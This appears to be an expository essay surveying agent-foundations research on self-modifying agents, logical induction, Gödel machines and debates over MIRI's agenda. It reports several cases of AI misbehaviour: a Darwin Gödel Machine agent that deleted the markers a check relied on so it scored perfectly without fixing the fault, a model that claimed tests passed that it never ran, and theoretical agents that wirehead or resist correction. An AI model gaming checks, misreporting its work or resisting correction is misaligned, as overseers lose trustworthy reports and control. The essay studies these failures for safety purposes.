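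Critch was mainly interested in a situation where the theorem helps. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose one player is a program that reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof, up to a certain length, that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, each program's choice depends on the other's, and you might expect both to find no proof and defect.

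In fact they cooperate if the length limit is high enough. One can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. Critch's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. Critch assumed that when the system proves a given proof valid, the length of this second proof grows in proportion to the length of the first. The newer argument allows it to grow as a power of the first proof's length.

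The programs cooperate because they find a proof that they will. The greenhouse can freeze no matter what anyone has proved about it, so the theorem doesn't help the parent in the same way.

### When an agent keeps its goals

So far the parent and the successor have had the same goal, and the question was whether the parent could trust the successor's reasoning. An agent might also choose a successor with a different goal. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would avoid doing so, because such a successor would be less likely to achieve the agent's current goal.

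Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, according to a utility function u that depends on what has happened so far. It tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility at the next step counts for 0.9 of a unit now, and the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At every step, the agent can also replace its utility function or its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions.

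Their example is a capable agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent would earn an average utility of 0.5 per step by playing honestly, for a total of 5. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. It expects a total of 10 if it types the command, so it does, and it stops caring about chess. It might then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop.

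A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and also predicts how it would act after changing that function. It foresees that its later self would have no reason to play well and would win few games. The change is therefore worth much less than 5 by its present utility function, so it keeps that function.

An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself and may ruin itself by accident. For example, a robot might take a shortcut through a puddle because its plan does not account for the effect of water on its circuits.

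Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will not change its utility function. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. This matters for safety because a designer wants to know that every optimal agent of this type will behave well, not just that one of them will.

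The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what every modification would do and can work out the value of any successor's future behaviour. Such an agent would not need the Löbian argument, because it could calculate how well the successor would perform. The theorem therefore explains why an agent would want a successor with the same goal, but not how it could recognise one that was smarter than itself. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, since a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

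Designers also do not always want an agent's goal to be stable. A realistic agent would resist correction, as Soares and Fallenstein feared. If the designers wanted the agent to learn better values over time, it might modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring if exploring lowered its expected utility.

### How small errors can grow

Real agents don't make perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when Everitt and colleagues' agent is slightly imperfect. Suppose it always chooses an action whose expected total is within ε of the best available. If it can modify itself, then the value it may be losing by step t, measured from that step onwards, is in the worst case about

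min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the largest total the agent could ever obtain, so once the loss reaches it there is nothing left to lose.

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 at the first step, which is a thousandth of the maximum total of 10. The possible loss grows to about 1, a tenth of the maximum, by step 45, and to 10 by step 67.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. It could change itself now into a version that will behave well for 66 steps and then achieve nothing for ever. At step 67 it would lose the full 10 units, but from the first step that loss counts for only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error. An agent that couldn't modify itself would choose again at step 67, and would again be within 0.01 of the best. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives more weight to the future,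 and a total loss stays within the same ε only if it begins more than 900 steps later.

Errors in what the agent knows cause larger losses at first, but the losses do not grow, because the agent still makes the best choices according to its nearly correct knowledge. It has no reason to turn itself into something it considers worse. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the worst-case loss is about 0.2 out of 10. If its predictions are wrong by a similar amount, the loss is about 1.7. Tětek and colleagues proved that the losses also do not grow for an agent that discounts the future at slightly the wrong rate.

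The formulas describe worst cases and are accurate only up to a constant factor. Tětek and colleagues assumed that the agent can change any part of itself at any time and that nobody ever corrects it. An agent whose errors were usually tiny, or whose programmers inspected it every ten steps, might do far better. But designers who want a guarantee can't ignore the worst case. Besides proving that an agent makes nearly optimal choices today, they would have to show that its errors can't include a disastrous change to itself that takes effect later.

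### Trust in one's own decisions

An agent might also want to change the way it makes decisions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust to cover every such change. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones to keep it.

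A thought experiment shows how an agent can fail to trust itself. A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. An agent that pays when asked gains $45 on average. After seeing heads, though, most decision theories recommend refusing, since paying can now only lose money. So before the toss, an agent that follows one of these theories would want to change itself into one that pays.

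Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. One version chooses a whole policy, which gives a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects the result, because it could achieve the same result by choosing a policy that behaves as the modified agent would.

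They did not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has settled every response in advance has no later decisions to trust, so the theorem does not address the Vingean principle. Another version of the theory has the agent choose one response at a time, which is more realistic but causes coordination problems. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice will be red, then pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times, even though pressing green both times would win more.

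Demski and colleagues proved that this second kind of agent also has no reason to modify itself if it expects no such coordination problems. The agent only has to know that it will use the same decision rule later, not what it will do. Because it weighs probabilities instead of looking for proofs, the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't arise in its original form.

The theorem allows only modifications that each change the agent's response to a single observation. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They are also unhappy with one of the assumptions, which requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A realistic agent would be uncertain about the results of calculations it had not yet done,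 and they had no tiling theorem for such an agent.

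## Does replacing proof with probability or testing solve the problem of trust?

Soares and Fallenstein raised the objection to their own agenda that Löb's theorem might be an obstacle only for agents that insist on proof. People rarely prove that a plan will work before they act on it, and a practical AI system would rarely do so either. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would have to weigh probabilities when they reason about smarter successors, but replied that many of the same obstacles carry over to early attempts to combine probability with logic.

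### Uncertainty about what one could work out

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with their ball-dropping contraption, now sealed in a box. If you don't know which machine is in the box, ordinary probability theory tells you how to weigh the possibilities. But suppose you have the complete blueprint, which shows everything that determines where the ball will come out, and the machine is so complicated that you haven't had time to trace the ball's path. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows.

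*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example about the digits of π. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical fact, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give the claim that it is a probability of zero. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say about 10%, but that answer violates the laws of probability.

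The greenhouse program is in the same position when it reads its successor's code.

No computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims can do everything people might want. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about every even number above 2, and anyone can check each number separately. You might want a reasoner's confidence in every true claim of this kind to approach certainty as it sees more cases. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that any computable method that achieves this and meets some other plausible conditions will come to disbelieve some true claims of a more complicated kind. An example of this kind of claim is the twin prime conjecture, which states that there is always a further pair of primes that differ by 2. To check even one case, you may have to search without knowing when to stop.

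### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

To judge its own reasoning, an agent needs a way to describe which of its beliefs are true. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is false.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with probability. Their language has a symbol P for the probabilities that the system itself gives to sentences, and the system obeys the rule

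if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if the system gives φ a probability between 30% and 40%, it is certain that it does.

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. The system can be certain that P(G) lies within any range around 0.5, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but it can't be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.5, because it would then conclude that G is false. Its knowledge of its own probabilities is therefore accurate to within any margin of error you choose, but never exact. Christiano and his co-authors proved that such probabilities exist, but their proof gives no way to calculate them.

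Replacing proof with probability does not get rid of the procrastination paradox. Suppose each day's agent presses the button if, and only if, the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* analyses this case using an idealised device, derived from Christiano's logic, that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. If the probability that some agent presses the button on Monday or later were below 1, the probability for Tuesday or later would also be below 1, since that period is part of the first. Monday's agent would then press the button, making the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. The probability must therefore be 1 for every day. Then no agent has a reason to press, and the device can consistently predict that nobody ever will, while still giving a probability of 1 that somebody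 does.

Christiano's own logic fails in a similar way, although the proof differs slightly. According to Soares and Fallenstein, Fallenstein showed in 2014 that some of the results about proof also hold under logical uncertainty.

A consistent system can be sure of an event that never happens. Yudkowsky wrote up a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains how this works in the version with proofs. If each theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, none of them can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of larger collections that also contain extra "numbers" greater than every ordinary one. Such a theory can consistently claim that someone presses the button on some day, because the day's number may be one of the extra ones.

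### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. They describe it as a stock market. Every claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each share, and a price of 75 cents means it gives the claim a probability of 75%. A slow, reliable process also publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

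Each trader is a program that places buy and sell orders every day based on the prices so far. It must compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't switch it from buying heavily to selling heavily.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The sentence is proved on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it could have lost if the sentence had been false. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $500 ahead by day 1,000. The trader has exploited the market because its profits grow without limit after risking only a limited loss. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of the permitted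 kind can exploit it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either one, and φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion weakens the standard set by an old argument for probability theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if your beliefs break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that is sure to lose you money. But a bookmaker can also do this by knowing a single mathematical fact that you don't, so you would have to know all of mathematics to be completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues ask only for protection against bookmakers with limited time to think.

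They proved that a computer program can always meet the criterion. Suppose a trader deals in the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If it could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price from 50 cents upwards, it would make money whatever the price was. But a permitted trader can't switch so suddenly. Between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, there must be one at which it does neither, and the market can set that price. Such prices also exist when a trader deals in many sentences at once. The program therefore works through a list of all the permitted traders, combining them into a single "supertrader" that includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade.

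The criterion forces prices to reflect patterns long before anyone has a proof. Suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input proves it for that input, but might take years. Let the nth sentence say that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If the market kept pricing these sentences below 99 cents, a trader could keep buying them and profit each time a run finished. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must eventually be close to $1, even if the run will not finish for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If nobody can predict the digits of π efficiently, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

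### What a logical inductor can trust

A logical inductor also comes to trust the theory it reasons about, within limits. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n increases. But the price of "arithmetic is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, approaches neither $1 nor $0. The first result is close to what the greenhouse program needed, since it and its successor will only ever use proofs short enough to find.

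The self-trust theorem concerns the reasoner's own later judgement. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the bar means "given that", and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as the days pass. For example, a logical inductor might consider what it would think about opening the vents if it knew that tomorrow it would be more than 95% sure that this was safe. In that case it would already be at least about 95% sure today.

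Löb's theorem prevented the proof-based agent from trusting its own theory in a similar way. The probabilistic principle avoids this problem because it supports only as much confidence as the later self has and never turns that confidence into certainty.

Even this principle would fail if the threshold p were sharp. Let χ be the sentence "tomorrow's price of χ is below 80 cents". Tomorrow's price will be so close to 80 cents that today it looks about 80% likely to be just below and 20% likely to be just above. If the price is above 80 cents, χ is false, so the probability of χ given such a price is zero. The principle requires it to be at least 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this failure with a gradual threshold, so that a price only slightly above 80 cents hardly counts as above it.

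*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in one's own reasoning. That holds in the long run, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with random numbers, the market would still meet the criterion. The greenhouse program has to decide tonight whether to hand over, and it cannot tell whether its estimates have become reliable. The known bounds on how fast the estimates improve are poor.

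Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses far too much computation and has no way to prioritize the questions that matter. It also assigns probabilities without choosing actions, so an agent would need a further theory to turn its beliefs into decisions. The self-trust theorem covers trust in a later stage of the same reasoner, whereas the goal of the greenhouse program is to hand over to a different one. The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they don't cover logical uncertainty.

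Logical induction therefore only partly answers the objection. It shows that a reasoner can trust its future beliefs without contradiction, so the strict form of the obstacle comes from requiring proof. But it doesn't give an agent a way to decide whether to approve a particular successor.

### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

Before MIRI took up the problem, Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a machine that makes such decisions by proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, its rewards and what the designers know about its surroundings. The machine's goal is to maximise

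u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

the total reward it expects from now until the end of its life at time T. It rewrites its code as soon as it finds a proof that doing so immediately will give a higher u than leaving the code alone. It can change any part of itself in this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose it earns 1 point an hour and has 1,000 hours left. One rewrite would double its earnings but end the search for further rewrites, for a total of 2,000 points. If the unchanged machine would find a rewrite after 100 hours that triples its earnings, waiting would earn 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points. The machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting, so it doesn't make that rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given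 its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

He also acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. This did not worry him much, because he thought people could not do much with such improvements either. Rewriting the proof searcher also brings back the greenhouse problem, since the machine would have to show that whatever the new searcher proves is worth acting on.

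People routinely accept unproved improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that helps an AI system test its code. The tool may help one system and confuse another, depending on how each system's language model was trained, and nobody knows how to derive from axioms which will happen. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), building a Gödel machine was not feasible until agents based on language models became powerful enough. The new systems became feasible partly because their designers stopped requiring proof.

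### A machine that rewrites itself on test results

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent uses records of its test results to propose a new feature, then adds that feature to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents can change their tools and ways of working, but not the language model or the rules for choosing parents.

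After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best attempt.

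Some of these gains carried over to new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The same design scored 28.9% on Polyglot with no further changes. But test scores can also overstate a successor's ability, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent had scored 38.0%, over 7 points more than on the full set.

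Requiring proof, or even an immediate gain, would have ruled out part of this progress. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers made the system always build on its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder, and the results were worse.

The method assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself, which is reasonable because changing its own code is a programming task. When the researchers used the original agent to make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which supports the assumption. But the score measures only how well an agent programs, so a successor that did well during the tests and badly afterwards would pass. Schmidhuber's machine would need a proof covering the rest of its life before it accepted such a successor. Zhang and colleagues warn that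 if the tests leave out safety, the process could make a system's faults worse with each generation. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in their own agents, which worked in isolated environments with strict time limits.

### A perfect score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all had passed, when it had run none.

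To detect this, the researchers had the program add markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. A model that invented a tool's output tended to copy the format of those records, including the markers, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had made something up. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such inventions and up to 1 more for using its tools.

One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached the perfect score of 2, after only two changes in its line of descent, by removing the markers from the records despite instructions to leave them alone. The fault was still there, but the check found nothing because the model could no longer copy the markers.

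The experiment covered only three programming tasks, and the researchers discovered the trick by reading the code. But it is direct evidence about what happens when a system approves its successors by their scores. The false solution scored higher than the honest one, so the search favoured it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such tricks were more common when they did not hide it.

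### Judging an agent by its descendants

Later systems use other measures or let the agent change more of itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 40%, while another solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. If both had the same number of offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to pick the first. A measure based on descendants would rank the second higher. This is closer to what Schmidhuber wanted, because it takes later rewrites into account. But it still relies on test scores, so a trick that raises the scores of an agent and its descendants will raise this measure too.

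The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This leaves less opportunity to test a new version before it is used. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains that the Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, can even change the procedure they use to modify themselves. The reported gains extend across several kinds of task. However, the more of the procedure an agent can rewrite, the less anyone can infer from an earlier version's success.

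Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable, so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. Weaver had proposed a similar restriction for agents that rely on proof. A fixed evaluator would prevent an agent from rewriting its own test. But the agent with the perfect score changed the records that the test examined, not the test itself, so the evaluator would also need evidence that the agent can't alter.

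## Do results about idealised reasoners apply to real systems?

Zhang and colleagues named the Darwin Gödel Machine after Schmidhuber's design, but they built it without using any theorem about proof or self-trust. An engineer could conclude that such theorems are safe to ignore. Between 2016 and 2018, several people who had studied MIRI's work closely doubted that it would apply to real systems.

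### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation considering a grant to MIRI, organised an unusually thorough outside review. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for review. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation in a proof assistant. Two of the foundation's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics also took part. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

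The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

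The review had some weaknesses. No outside academic reviewed logical induction, which MIRI thought was more impressive than its older work, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Two of the advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had already argued against much of MIRI's case in 2013. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most favourable. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions. They were not impressed, but anyone who accepts MIRI's reasoning needs another way to tell whether it was making progress.

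Open Philanthropy called its judgement about the agenda's relevance tentative. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years but repeated the earlier reservations.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the work on world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI was an unsatisfying account of reasoning, and that people might be unable to correct some advanced systems. But he thought there was only about a 25% chance that this work would apply to early advanced AI. He lowered his estimate that it would significantly help to about 20% because few AI researchers strongly supported it, and then to about 10% because he thought other safety research would probably make it unnecessary.

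Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. He would have expected an approach that works for advanced systems to help with existing ones too. He also suspected that any approximation practical to run might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Even a correct description can be useless. Someone might show that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction and still have no idea why it fails on certain inputs.

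Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because AI researchers already used its ingredients, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through sequences of moves. He thought probability theory was a better example because it guides people who design systems that never carry out its calculations exactly.

Suppose a program has to predict the next word of a sentence, which is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. Programmers usually penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came. If it gives "tea" a probability of q, the average penalty is

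−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

If an event has probability 0.7, a program can be penalised by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. When the program gives the event probability q, its expected penalty is about 0.76 for q = 0.9 and about 0.61, the lowest possible value, for q = 0.7. So the programmers know that this penalty favours accurate probabilities, whatever happens inside the program.

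This answers Dewey's worry that nobody could run the ideal method exactly. It doesn't show that MIRI's theories would be as useful as probability theory, which people had applied to dice and insurance long before computers existed. Logical induction has no such record of use. Soares says that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably help in a similar way, but that restates the hope rather than supporting it.

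Dewey preferred to train systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of. He cited Christiano's argument that a roughly correct understanding of what people want would be enough for such a system to ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, and that people could then correct its remaining mistakes.

Soares worried more about small design mistakes that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. Programs that copy text without checking its length can overwrite other parts of memory, and attackers still exploit this. Soares thought a flawed system was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to simply not work, or to be unsafe in a way its developers noticed but couldn't fix.

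Dewey has been right so far about what kind of system would arrive. He thought MIRI's work was least likely to apply to systems resembling the machine learning of 2017, and the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied in 2026 are neural networks trained on large amounts of human writing. He also expected that if a lack of theory caused unforeseen failures, some would appear in weaker systems first. The coding agent that removed the markers from its records is a failure of this kind, and researchers caught it by reading its code. But Dewey was fairly sure that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, so early failures can't settle the question.

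### Removing confusion

MIRI's defenders also reply that the theory was never meant to supply an algorithm. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the aim "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. One of MIRI's examples is that in 1700 even good mathematicians could get confused by asking what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Mathematicians now say that two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since you can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. This definition prevents mistakes even though nobody runs it on a computer.

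Alex Altair, an independent researcher, writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) that deconfusion is the only principle guiding his choice of research. He wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, and does not expect the proofs to produce a provably safe general AI.

This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI and logical induction are too slow. But it is much harder to tell whether people have become less confused than whether an algorithm works. Altair's own test is whether he can eventually convince others. One of his readers worried about how anyone would know the work was making real progress, and Altair expected even incremental results to take years.

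### Momentum and fitness

A theory can remove confusion only if there is something simple enough to understand. Richard Ngo doubted that there is, and in September 2018 he named the assumption "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his description of it as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness".

Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, because human thinking and neural networks are both messy. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity for any object, but fitness has no such formula because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. A white coat, for example, hides a hare in snow but exposes it on bare ground. In Ngo's view, even a much smarter agent might be a patchwork that only roughly has "beliefs" and "goals". He later restated the disagreement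 as one about how much we can learn from the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people are worried about.

Some readers replied that biologists have useful general theories about evolution anyway. For example, Ronald Fisher explained why most species have about equal numbers of males and females without a formula for the fitness of an elephant or a finch. Suppose 100 males and 200 females have 300 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average 3 offspring and the females 1.5. Parents who have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency to have sons will spread until the numbers are even.

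So intelligence could be as complicated as fitness and still obey some simple laws. But Fisher's argument gives an average over a population, and people who want to trust an AI system need to know about that particular system.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, published in October 2018, defends the idealised approach with an imaginary world where people want to send a rocket to the moon but nobody has discovered Newton's mechanics or calculus. A small group of mathematicians studies how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth for ever, ignoring the air. A critic objects that real rockets aren't cannonballs. The mathematicians answer that if nobody can solve even this simple case, nobody understands the subject well enough to aim a rocket.

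To orbit near the ground, the cannonball would need a speed of √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres a second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. No cannon could fire it that fast, but engineers use the same mechanics to guide rockets. The dialogue explains well why someone might study a machine that nobody will build. But it doesn't answer Ngo, because Yudkowsky chose a subject that turned out to have simple laws.

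### Definitions that survive a determined search

In 2022 John Wentworth gave a different reason for wanting exact concepts. He argued that a powerful search exploits any gap between a rough measure and what it is supposed to measure. Layzell's search did this when it produced a radio.

His example is a piece of secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. Even if the designers make sure that the signal has no correlation with the secret data inside, it can still reveal some of that data, because correlation is only a rough measure of a leak. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the signal is its square, the correlation is exactly zero. But an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret, and one who receives a 1 knows that it isn't 0. On average she learns about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. The designers should have required zero mutual information, Shannon's measure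 of how much one quantity reveals about another. She could then learn nothing about the secret from the signal alone, however clever she was.

Wentworth wants definitions of goals and agents that are as reliable as the definition of mutual information. He argues that rough definitions won't suffice, and his argument applies to any system that searches hard enough, including a neural network. But Shannon's success in defining information doesn't show that anyone can find a comparable definition of what a person wants.

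### AIXI inside its own world

Soares and Fallenstein criticised AIXI because it is not part of the world it predicts. Researchers have since worked out more precisely what goes wrong.

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate, but no program can compute AIXI itself. If two AIXI agents play a game, each one's environment is therefore missing from its hypotheses, and the usual guarantees about its predictions no longer apply. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein solved this part of the problem with reflective oracles, which also appear in the analysis of the procrastination paradox. Their agents' hypotheses include environments containing agents like themselves. No ordinary program can do what the oracle does, so the solution is still an idealisation.

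AIXI also has trouble reasoning about its own destruction. Its hypotheses predict the next observation, but a destroyed computer receives none. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that AIXI's mathematics already allows for some chance that no next observation will come, which they interpreted as the chance of death. Death counts as zero reward from then on, so it is the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best outcome, and the agent will seek it. A sensible agent's wish to survive should not depend on this choice of reward scale. The agent also becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it has survived, even if it has only been lucky.

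In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that AIXI has the failures people had long attributed to it. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This makes the agent part of the world it models but creates a new difficulty. Suppose the agent has taken the left road every morning for years and has become almost certain that it always will. To decide properly, it still has to predict what would happen if it turned right, and for that it must rely on the few hypotheses in which it does. These may be strange hypotheses that contain little information about the road.

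Real systems already do things that AIXI's formula leaves out. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited their own code, whereas AIXI's formula assumes that no action can affect its own computation. Work on the theory continues. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index lists several posts by Wyeth on AIXI from 2025 and 2026, and the July 2026 announcement of a group called AIXI Labs.

### The six topics since 2014

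Soares and Fallenstein's agenda covered the four topics that Dewey assessed and two others, error tolerance (designing agents that let people correct them) and value specification (giving an agent the right goals). Dewey noted that AI researchers had taken much more interest in these two.

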